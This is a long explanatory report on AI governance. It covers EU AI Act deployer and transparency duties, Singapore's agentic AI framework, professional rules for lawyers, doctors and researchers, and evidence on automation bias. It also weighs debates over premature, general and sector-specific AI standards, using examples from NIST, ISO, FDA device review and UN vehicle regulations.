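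### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a binding checklist for deployers. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, suspend use if a serious risk appears, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Before using such a system on its workers, an employer must inform them and their representatives.

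These duties start on the same postponed dates as the provider's duties, which for hiring software means December 2027. Under the European Union's amendments, the rules apply to a system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers whole product types, so an employer could buy a product in 2029 that has not changed since 2027 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

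An organisation that uses an AI system outside the supplier's instructions can also take on all the duties of a provider. For example, a company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, so the Act treats the company as the provider. The original supplier normally has to help by sharing documents and known limitations, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A small firm could therefore take on a provider's duties by writing one prompt, and have no right to the supplier's help in meeting them.

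Article 27 also requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. It does not cover ordinary private employers. The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already carry out, and require the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for the purpose.

The European Union also weakened the duty on staff knowledge. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not "guarantee any specific level". Legislators argued that the stricter duty burdened small firms. A company could easily meet the new one with a short course that taught staff little. Under Article 26, people who oversee high-risk systems will still need to be competent,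 though the Act does not say how to measure competence. The amendments require the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 26, but set no deadline.

### Telling people about AI

The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, providers must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Deployers must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake, or at certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They must also inform anyone on whom they use a system that reads emotions or sorts people by biometric features.

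A deepfake needs a label even if nobody means to deceive, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, commenting on the Commission's draft guidelines in May. A company would probably have to label a realistic AI video of its chief executive even if she had consented to it. The Commission issued the final version in July as *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). National authorities enforce the rules for most deployers, and more than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on labelling, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

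The rule on text has a large exception. A local newspaper that publishes an AI-written report on the council's budget must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The exception is reasonable if reviewers find the errors, but if they mostly skim and approve, readers lose the warning and get a report that is little more accurate.

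### Singapore's framework for agents

AI agents make reviewing harder still, because they act as well as write, and can update a database or make a payment before anyone has checked the planned action. Singapore published guidance on agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. It builds on a more general framework from 2020, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls the new framework the world's first specifically for agents.

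It has four parts:

- assess and limit the risks before deployment
- make humans meaningfully accountable
- use technical controls
- enable end users to act responsibly

A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices might let it pay known suppliers up to a fixed sum, which the company has to choose, and require a manager's approval for payments to any new bank account. The limit works even when the manager is busy or careless, so it is more dependable than telling the manager to watch everything the agent does.

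Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers companies that use other firms' agents as well as those that build their own. A company is in a difficult position if it must answer for an agent that only the supplier understands.

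The regulator revised the framework on 20 May, after only four months. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the new version draws on industry comments and adds case studies on third-party agents, multi-agent systems and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Fintech News Singapore reports that the regulator is concerned users may over-trust systems that have been reliable in the past.

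### Rules for lawyers, doctors and researchers

Rules for individual professionals who use AI tend to be more concrete than the general advice, because professionals already had duties to check their work and protect confidential information. For American lawyers, the main national text is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It is advisory, and the states set the binding rules. In medicine, the Federation of State Medical Boards published recommendations the same year, and privacy law and state laws add firmer duties.

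Academic conferences set many of the rules on AI use for computer scientists. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors submitting papers to its 2027 meeting to use AI. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for its 2026 meeting but now permits it if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

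| | Law (US) | Medicine (US) | Computer science research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking output | The lawyer decides how much checking the tool and task require, and answers for the result | The doctor must apply their own judgment and answers for the decision | Human authors answer for the whole paper |
| Confidentiality | Clients must give informed consent before a lawyer enters their information into a tool that learns from it | Suppliers that handle patient data must accept duties under health privacy law | STOC makes papers public but keeps reviews confidential |
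| Disclosure | To clients in some circumstances, and to judges who require it | In California, to patients who receive AI-written clinical messages, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them | STOC and FAccT require authors to disclose substantive use |

All three professions hold a person responsible for the result and don't accept blaming the software as an excuse. They differ on disclosure: a lawyer may often use AI without telling anyone, while a computer scientist has to report any substantive use. Under California's rule, the patient doesn't have to be told if a professional has reviewed the text, which is the same exception as in the EU's rule on text. FAccT's reversal within a year also suggests that disclosure rules are less settled than the principle of personal responsibility.

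STOC went further than disclosure because its committee doubted that authors always understood what they submitted. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymity, made the papers public and required a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Because the papers are public, reviewers who use AI don't breach confidentiality, but lawyers and doctors can't solve that problem by making their clients' and patients' information public.

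The video tests understanding more directly than a signed statement would. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but a human author must appear and speak. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. That rule seems harsh on a nervous speaker with a correct proof, and it fits poorly with the committee's assurance that the paper remains the main thing under review.

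The rules also differ between STOC's documents. In its explanation, STOC expects all authors to disclose fully how they used AI, and suggests including a paragraph on the subject even if they used none. In its call for papers, it exempts minor copy-editing. An author who used a chatbot only to fix grammar and didn't disclose it could therefore comply with the call for papers but not with the explanation.

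The committee presents this as an experiment, and the first figures are mixed. It had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. Without the limit there might have been more. At 25 minutes each, the videos would total almost 700 hours. If one person watched each video, that would be about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is feasible for a conference, but a company whose staff produce thousands of AI-assisted documents a week could not ask for a video with each one.

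### How well people catch AI errors

Nearly all of this guidance relies on a person, usually called the "human in the loop", to notice when the AI is wrong. Recent experiments suggest that people are a much weaker safeguard than this phrase implies if they see the AI's answer first.

One of them, *No Thoughts Just AI* by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025), asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Participants with no AI recommendations, or with simulated ones that were unbiased, chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. Those whose recommendations favoured one racial group followed that preference up to 90% of the time. The participants were not recruiters deciding about real jobs, and professionals might do better. But a recruiter reviewing a biased CV tool's shortlist is in much the same position, and the experiment gives little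 reason to expect the review to remove the bias.

Professional training does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

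The doctors given correct advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so training may still have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. It does show that doctors were still vulnerable to serious mistakes after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most companies are likely to offer under the weakened Article 4.

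Better models may make the reviewer's job harder. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. Someone who reviews AI output that is nearly always right faces a similar task. The number of missed errors could still fall, because the model makes fewer, even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

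People sometimes skip even easy checks. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which the lawyers' papers cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that the client had done with AI, although looking up a case takes only a minute or two and lawyers clearly had a duty to do it.

Organisations that deploy AI can strengthen and test human review as well as appoint a reviewer. A recruiter could score a sample of CVs before seeing the software's ranking, which gives an independent opinion to compare with it. The employer could also add known mistakes to the recruiter's queue and count how many the recruiter catches. If the recruiter catches 20 of 50 wrongly rejected applicants, the employer knows that its human check misses more than half of such errors, and can decide whether the software is safe to use with that level of checking. Neither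 the AI Act nor the NIST framework sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an employer can meet the requirement for human oversight without knowing how many errors its reviewer misses.

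## The case that general guidance is premature

Governments asked for human review of AI before anyone had shown that reviewers catch most errors. Critics think that much of the guidance on the newest AI systems is also unproven, and that standards bodies should wait for better evidence.

### The argument and who accepts it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts do not agree on which practices make the newest AI systems safe.
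2. These systems change faster than a committee can agree on a standard.
3. A poor early standard is hard to remove, and until it goes it reassures people without good reason.
4. Standards bodies should therefore wait before they write general standards for the newest systems.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a few years without a standard would do less harm than a few years with a poor one. That conclusion applies only to the newest systems, such as frontier models and the agents companies build on them, so someone could accept it and still tell a hospital to keep a list of its AI tools.

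Many specialists accept part of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* concedes that "there is little scientific consensus" on how to evaluate particular dangers, but still offers best practices. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent", but describes several topics as ready for standards. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi accept that formal standards bodies are too slow for the newest problems, and want those bodies to concentrate on older ones. Cihon rejects the conclusion and urges AI laboratories to engage with standards bodies "sooner rather than later". The disagreement is therefore about which subjects should wait, and who should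 write the rules in the meantime.

### Where experts agree

In December 2025 an international network of government AI institutes met in San Diego to compare how its members evaluate AI models. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement and five open questions.

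The agreement mostly covers good scientific habits. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, check for mistakes and state their uncertainty. The open questions are closer to what a buyer or regulator would want to know. One is how to test a whole AI system, such as an agent with access to other software, not only the model inside it. Another is whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls even the agreed points a "preliminary consensus".

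The network completed its first guidance in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how to run existing automated tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* does not cover red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), tests of agents, or studies of how much a model adds to a person's abilities. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France have each published an answer to one of the open questions, but each answer is the view of a single member.

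### Disagreement and neglect

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management into three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a poor fit between AI and established risk management, and a failure to apply what people already agree on. Waiting for better science would not help with the third type, because experts already agree on the practice and companies fail to follow it.

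The table shows the number of problems of each type. It omits one of the 39, on how to anticipate distant consequences, because its type is unclear.

| Stage | No consensus | Poor fit | Failure to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Identifying risks | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Analysing risks | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Deciding which risks to accept | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reducing risks | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **18** | **12** |

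Only about a fifth of the problems are disagreements about the science, and most of those concern how to analyse risk. For example, experts have not agreed on how much access to give outside assessors. Assessors who see only a model's answers miss faults that deeper access would reveal, but deeper access could expose the developer's secrets. Experts also disagree about how to make "unlearning" last. This technique suppresses dangerous knowledge in a trained model, but attackers can often restore it, for instance with some extra training.

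The problems of fit arise because older industries express risk in ways that AI developers can't yet match. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier developers' capability thresholds don't state how likely a harm is or how many people it would affect, so nobody can compare them with the aviation figure. Developers could try to estimate probabilities instead, but they have little data for a danger that has never occurred.

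Organisations often fail to apply agreed practice. Most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Developers often set thresholds without the safety margin called for in the European code of practice. Only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

A standard could help with the last group now by spelling out what a list of misuses or an incident report must contain. The 18 problems of fit are harder to assign, because some may need new science and a supporter of waiting could reasonably count several as reasons to wait. The counts are only a rough guide, since Ziosi and colleagues offer their list as illustrative and warn that a subject with few listed problems may simply be poorly understood.

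### Speed and revision

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A three-year project that began when ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 would finish this month, after many new models had been released. European standards can take longer. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from request to citation, and it deals with quality management, which changes less than the technology does.

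One reply is that a standard can be revised if it turns out to be wrong. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that an ISO or IEC committee can in theory start a revision whenever it chooses, without waiting for the usual five-year review. But a substantial revision needs new drafts and new votes, so the reply works much less well for formal standards than for guidance. Singapore's regulator, which needed no international vote, updated its framework for agents after four months.

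### The Oxford proposal

For their June 2025 paper, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them and people in rival organisations. They wanted this range because standards-makers have an interest in making more standards. One interviewee complained that some standards-makers treat every problem as one for ISO to solve.

The interviews concerned a single case, standards for making large language models fairer. The case is useful because an older version of the problem, bias in software that sorts people or things into categories, has been studied for years and is much better understood. The CV tool in the earlier example either shortlists an applicant or doesn't, so an employer can compare the rates for men and women. A chatbot that writes job references is harder to assess. It might praise men for leadership and women for kindness, perhaps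 only in one language or only when the request contains certain words. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a specification on treating bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, but it does not deal specifically with language models.

The interviewees described four obstacles:

- **Adoption.** Few companies use the international AI standards, partly because so many similar documents compete for their attention. ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception.
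- **Values.** Committees settle disputes on technical grounds, but fairness also depends on ethics and national law. One interviewee said that a standard based on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain.
- **Participation.** Small firms, campaign groups and poorer countries struggle to take part. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.
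- **Speed.** Committees take years, and efforts to include more people can slow them further, because newcomers reopen questions that the group had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi also think AI needs more layers of rules than most products. A standard for shipping containers can give the dimensions and the required performance, and a manufacturer needs little else. An AI standard might require a developer to test for bias before release, but someone still has to specify which test to use, and the best test may change within months. Roberts and Ziosi call the general rule a "standard" and the technical detail a "specification."

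Roberts and Ziosi consider three ways forward. New organisations could replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards. They doubt that this would work for safety. Companies gain directly when their networks connect but gain much less from preventing harm to strangers, so they need outside pressure. Formal bodies already have ties to governments and certifiers. The formal bodies could instead make more use of their fast-track procedures, but these would still be slow compared with AI development, and with less scrutiny a company could more easily push through a text that suits it.

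Roberts and Ziosi prefer to divide the work. Formal bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is well established, mainly through standards for processes and management. More flexible groups, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes, would handle "leading-edge" issues. Roberts and Ziosi call these groups "regulatory intermediaries" because they turn a general rule into instructions that a company can follow.

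The international network's guidance gives this proposal some support. The network finished the document about seven months after its San Diego meeting, in less than half the time of ISO's shortest schedule. But it was that fast partly because it left out the hardest subjects, so it is not yet clear that flexible groups can settle a difficult question quickly.

A drawback of this division is that many of the flexible groups consist of AI companies, which would then write the details of their own rules on the newest and perhaps most dangerous problems. Government institutes are more independent, but Roberts and Ziosi found that these institutes had weak links with the standards committees, whereas two outside groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already had formal ones. Fairness is only one case, as they acknowledge, and a less political subject such as cybersecurity might suit a formal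 committee better. They leave open how anyone would decide that a leading-edge issue has become a trailing-edge one.

### Which topics NIST considers ready

NIST's 2024 plan comes closest to an official answer. For each topic, NIST considered how widely people recognise the need for a standard, how much international work would improve the standard, how much an early standard would achieve, and how good the underlying science is. It made these judgments without a scoring system and would like a more rigorous method.

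| NIST's group | Topics | Main gaps in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology; testing methods; origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; sharing information about systems and data; training data; incident response | Red-teaming; watermarks; how to set a risk tolerance |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Energy and other resource use; conformity assessment; datasets for testing | Agreed ways to measure energy; finished standards to assess against |
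| Needed, but requiring foundational work | Explaining a system's outputs; arranging how people and AI make decisions together; performance of AI hardware | Evidence of which explanations help, and for what |

Even the "ready" topics contain parts that were not ready, of which risk tolerance is probably the most important. NIST wrote that more foundational work was needed on how organisations can best determine and apply it. Yet the European code of practice and the draft European standard on risk management both call for companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company that complies with either is using a method that NIST did not consider mature.

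The official grouping has hardly changed since. The edition that Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) prepared contains only minor editorial updates, and NIST's March slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), show the same three groups.

Work on individual topics has moved at different speeds. To save time, NIST now writes "zero drafts", nearly complete proposals that a standards body can take over. In July 2026 it released one on what developers should publish about their models and datasets. Its zero draft on testing was still an outline, two years after NIST had put testing methods in the urgent group. The finished text will describe how to plan tests in general rather than focus on particular methods. Another 2026 NIST draft, on an approach called the TEVV-Athlon, helps each organisation build tests to suit its own needs. This is sensible for a single organisation, but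 a buyer will find it hard to compare two suppliers that have designed different tests.

Conformity assessment has advanced more than its place in the table suggests. ISO published its rules for certifiers of AI management systems in 2025, and SC 42 is working on ISO/IEC 42007, which covers schemes for assessing AI. This progress was easier because ISO/IEC 42001 had already set requirements for assessors to check.

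Standards bodies sometimes start work before the research is mature. NIST is contributing to an SC 42 project on human-machine teaming, ISO/IEC 25589, although it puts the design of human-AI decision-making in its least mature group. European committees have less choice about when to start, because the AI Act requires human oversight whether or not researchers know how to make it effective. On NIST's assessment, a general delay would needlessly hold back work on terminology and documentation, but some projects already under way may be too early.

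### Forced password changes

AI standards are too recent to provide much evidence that poor standards are hard to remove, so that evidence has to come from older technologies. Computer security is a clear example. By 1985 the US Defense Department was recommending that people change their passwords at least once a year. NIST and its predecessor gave similar advice for decades, and many employers shortened the period to 90 days. The reasoning seemed sound, because changing a password would lock out anyone who had stolen the old one.

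In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina studied more than 7,700 old university accounts whose owners had been required to change their passwords regularly. Many people had made small, predictable changes, such as raising a number by one. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess a later one in fewer than five attempts. NIST advised organisations in 2017 to stop requiring routine changes, and in 2025 it prohibited the requirement for systems that follow its rules. An organisation should still require a change when it has evidence of a theft.

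The rule therefore lasted for more than 30 years, including seven after the North Carolina study. Even after that, the 2022 version of the payment card industry's security standard still offered a change every 90 days as one way to protect accounts that rely on a password alone. Other organisations had copied the rule into their own policies and audits, and each had to remove it separately. The rule was also easy to check, since an auditor could confirm in minutes that every password was less than 90 days old, and the company could take this as a sign that its accounts were safe.

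The history of the password rule supports the worry about lock-in and false assurance, but it gives less support to waiting for agreement. Passwords hardly changed during those decades, so the speed of technology was not the cause. Most experts agreed on the rule, though few had tested it on real users, so a committee that waited only for consensus would have adopted it anyway.

Human review of AI output may prove similar to forced password changes. It sounds sensible, almost every document recommends it, and an auditor can easily confirm that a company has appointed a reviewer. But the experiments on biased hiring advice and flawed medical advice suggest that the reviewer may miss much of what matters. The comparison is imperfect, because forced changes sometimes made passwords worse, whereas a weak reviewer still catches some errors. Still, it suggests that committees should ask for trials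 with real users before requiring a practice, even when nobody objects to it.

### OSI and TCP/IP

The history of computer networks supports the opposite view. In the late 1970s ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of standards for connecting computers of any make. A smaller group of researchers, funded by the US Defense Department, was developing a rival set, TCP/IP. Governments and large companies supported OSI, and in 1988 the US government told its agencies to include it in the networks they bought from 1990 onward. But TCP/IP became the basis of the internet.

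Many agencies kept using TCP/IP because it already worked and cost little. OSI products were late, complicated and expensive. In 1995 NIST changed the federal rule so that agencies could choose other standards, and by then TCP/IP was clearly dominant. Some of the OSI work is still in use, including the format of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

OSI is a good example of a committee trying to settle a technology before people had enough experience of using it. But it doesn't illustrate lock-in well. Although OSI was an official standard with a government mandate, it failed within about a decade because buyers had something better.

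TCP/IP is the better example of lock-in, even though it came from a more informal process. Vint Cerf, one of its designers, has said that he chose the length of its addresses for what he thought was an experiment. It allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than there are people. Engineers published a replacement in 1995, but much of the internet still uses the old version. The world would have become dependent on an early design even if the formal bodies had done nothing.

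Roberts and Ziosi point out one weakness in the comparison with AI. A network standard is useful only if other people use it too, so buyers quickly notice one that doesn't work and tend to settle on a single winner. Two AI companies can test for biological risks in completely different ways without inconveniencing their customers. Buyers are therefore less likely to drive out a bad safety standard, and no more likely to reward a good one. If a poor AI standard does become hard to remove, it will more probably be because laws, contracts and certificates refer to it.

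### What companies do in the meantime

If standards bodies wait, developers will keep releasing models under their own rules, which customers and governments may come to treat as normal. This is the most serious objection to waiting, because it undermines the assumption that waiting is the cautious choice.

Many developers now judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each new model could be up to 5% riskier than the one before, the risk could be 63% higher after ten releases without any company breaking its rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and note that companies do not share a baseline. A standard could fix the baseline at a particular date without first settling how to measure every danger.

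Companies can drop their own rules more easily than an international standard, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its promise to pause. A supporter of waiting could cite this in reply. But a rule that only its author can change gives outsiders little protection, and informal choices can also last, as the TCP/IP addresses did.

Cihon makes a more hopeful case for starting early. A standard can require safe ways of working even when nobody can specify a safe product, and people who regularly work in these ways may come to take them for granted. He also argues that laboratories could build trust by publicly committing to the same standard, since each would learn something about how the others work without seeing their secrets. He points out that international standards have already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries.

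NIST lends this some support, since it considers process frameworks especially important while good measurements are lacking. But the figure of 160 countries shows that standards can spread, and is little evidence of how much safer they made anyone. Practices can spread even if they don't work, as forced password changes did. The laboratories that Cihon most wanted to influence have also been slow to take part. In 2019 he found leading laboratories "conspicuously absent" from standards work, and six years later Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said much the same of several companies, including OpenAI.

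Early process standards are therefore a reasonable risk when they require a habit that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as recording who approved a release. The risk is greater when a company may rely on the habit instead of stronger protection.

### Standards that offer no way to comply

A committee without an agreed method can say so in its standard. Supporters of waiting tend to overlook this option and assume that the committee must write either a weak standard or none. Suppose experts can't agree on how to show that a model will not help someone make a biological weapon. The standard could state that no accepted method exists, and that nobody may claim to conform on this point until one does. A weak standard would instead require "appropriate" tests, and almost any developer could claim to have met it.

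IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, ranks these functions in four levels. Its 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at every level except the lowest, and an engineer who does so anyway must justify it. In 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a report on AI in safety functions that sorts AI technologies into three classes. The third is for technologies that engineers cannot show to be safe enough with any known set of methods.

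This approach deals with false assurance better than silence does, because a company can't present its own untested method as accepted practice when a recognised standard states that there isn't one. It also shows researchers exactly what is missing. Under the AI Act, providers couldn't rely on the standard where it had a gap, but they could still use their own methods, which is harder. Where a law made certification compulsory, the same gap would keep the product off the market. Companies that sell such products have little reason to vote for a standard that leaves this gap, so governments would probably have to ask for one.

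## The case for standards written sector by sector

Some critics want a separate standard for each industry because what counts as safe depends on what people use a system for. A two-second delay in a chatbot is a minor annoyance, but a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 33 metres in that time. Better science would not remove this objection to general standards. Roberts and Ziosi, by contrast, would divide the work by how mature each subject is.

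### Yoo's argument

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the fullest case for sector-by-sector standards in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (2026). He notes that several companies usually build an AI product together. One supplies data, another trains a general model, a third adapts it and a fourth puts it to use. Each needs to know what it is getting from the one before, and standards can specify that. But Yoo thinks it unrealistic to expect one standard to govern vehicles, health care, hiring, finance and criminal law.

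The essay proposes five components of an effective standard:

| Component | What it covers | Yoo's example or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Performance requirements | What the system must do in its particular use | IEEE 2846, on automated driving, deals with seven common traffic scenarios |
| Data disclosure | Sources, range and age of the training data, and how much of it is synthetic | Zillow lost over $1 billion on an algorithm for buying houses when the pandemic changed the market |
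| Validation methods | How the developer tested the system | IEEE 2846 lists seven methods, from simulation to driving on public roads |
| Protection against attacks | Steps against poisoned training data and malicious prompts | Too much published detail would help attackers |
| Acceptable risk | How much remaining risk the supplier accepts | A model that is 99.999% accurate still errs about once in 100,000 uses |

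NIST and ISO already cover data, testing and security in general terms. The biggest difference is that a standard for one industry can specify how well a product has to work. On risk, Yoo is closer to the general standards than the rest of the essay suggests, since the supplier still states what risk it regards as acceptable.

Yoo does propose a way to judge that risk, taken from Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body. Regulators should compare an AI system with what would happen without it, not with a world free of risk. Suppose doctors working alone miss 20 of every 100 tumours, and doctors with an AI tool miss 12. By this test the tool helps 8 patients, even though 12 tumours are still missed, provided it does not also cause many false alarms.

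This rule is sensible, but somebody has to choose the alternative to compare against. A self-driving car might be safer than the average driver, when that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and still be more dangerous than a careful one. The alternative to a diagnostic tool may be a specialist in one town and no examination at all in the next. A hiring tool could discriminate less than the recruiter it replaces and still break the law. The 0.8 mark in American hiring avoids the need to choose an alternative by comparing groups of applicants with one another.

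### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Its main final guidance specific to AI covers change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it expects to modify its model, how it will test each modification and what the effects could be. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before the guidance, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

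The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers them from design to use, has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. British and American standards bodies have also published a guide, BS/AAMI 34971, on applying the risk management standard for medical devices to machine learning.

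Pass marks for AI devices apply to individual products, and none of these documents contains a general one. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Before the trial, which enrolled 900 people, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears). The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. At that sensitivity it would miss about 13 of every 100 people with the disease, but many people with diabetes skip their regular eye examination, so some of them would otherwise have had no test.

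The company would have had to persuade the FDA that such targets were adequate before it could sell the product. The supplier of hiring software under the draft European standard can set its own limit and confirm for itself that the software meets it. Medicine's main advantage is therefore that an outsider reviews the targets before patients depend on the product.

Generative AI makes such marks harder to set. A photograph either shows the disease or doesn't, but a chatbot that discusses symptoms can give many different good and bad answers. In an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the FDA suggests judging risk by how much the software does on its own and by what happens if it is wrong. The agency also proposes a "competency-based assessment", which MedTech Dive compares to the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors undergo.

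Under this approach, manufacturers would choose the tests, scoring rules, expert judges and acceptance criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). They might then confirm the results in a clinic, for instance by running the software alongside normal care without letting it influence treatment. Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA's paper is not even draft guidance, and formal policy could be years away. British regulators are still developing their approach too, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, a report from an October conference.

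Medical regulators have decades of experience with trials and a clear idea of what counts as harm to a patient. If even they don't yet know how to set a pass mark for a medical chatbot, dividing standards by sector will not by itself make up for immature science.

### Road vehicles

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for self-driving vehicles. It produced two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 suits places such as Europe and Japan, where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also work in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month later, though countries that use the second text must first write it into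 national law.

Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring vehicles after sale. They must also present a safety case showing that the system drives at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The UN forum set no numerical threshold for that comparison. Its rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed addition to the guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they define such a driver, and no method would count as better than another. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, also provides a method but no general pass mark.

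The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles are more exact. They require a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

The EU also has a formula for what happens when another car cuts in. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash if this time is greater than

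v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and β is the vehicle's maximum braking, normally 6 m/s². The delay before it starts to brake, ρ, is 0.1 seconds, and the time the brakes take to reach full force, τ, is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the result is 0.69 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, or a gap of just under 8 metres. If the other car cuts in only 5 metres ahead, the time is 0.6 seconds and the EU accepts that a crash may be unavoidable.

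A technician can stage this on a test track and see whether the cars touch, so it is much closer to the probe test for kettles than anything in the general AI standards is. A manufacturer may use other figures if it documents them and shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

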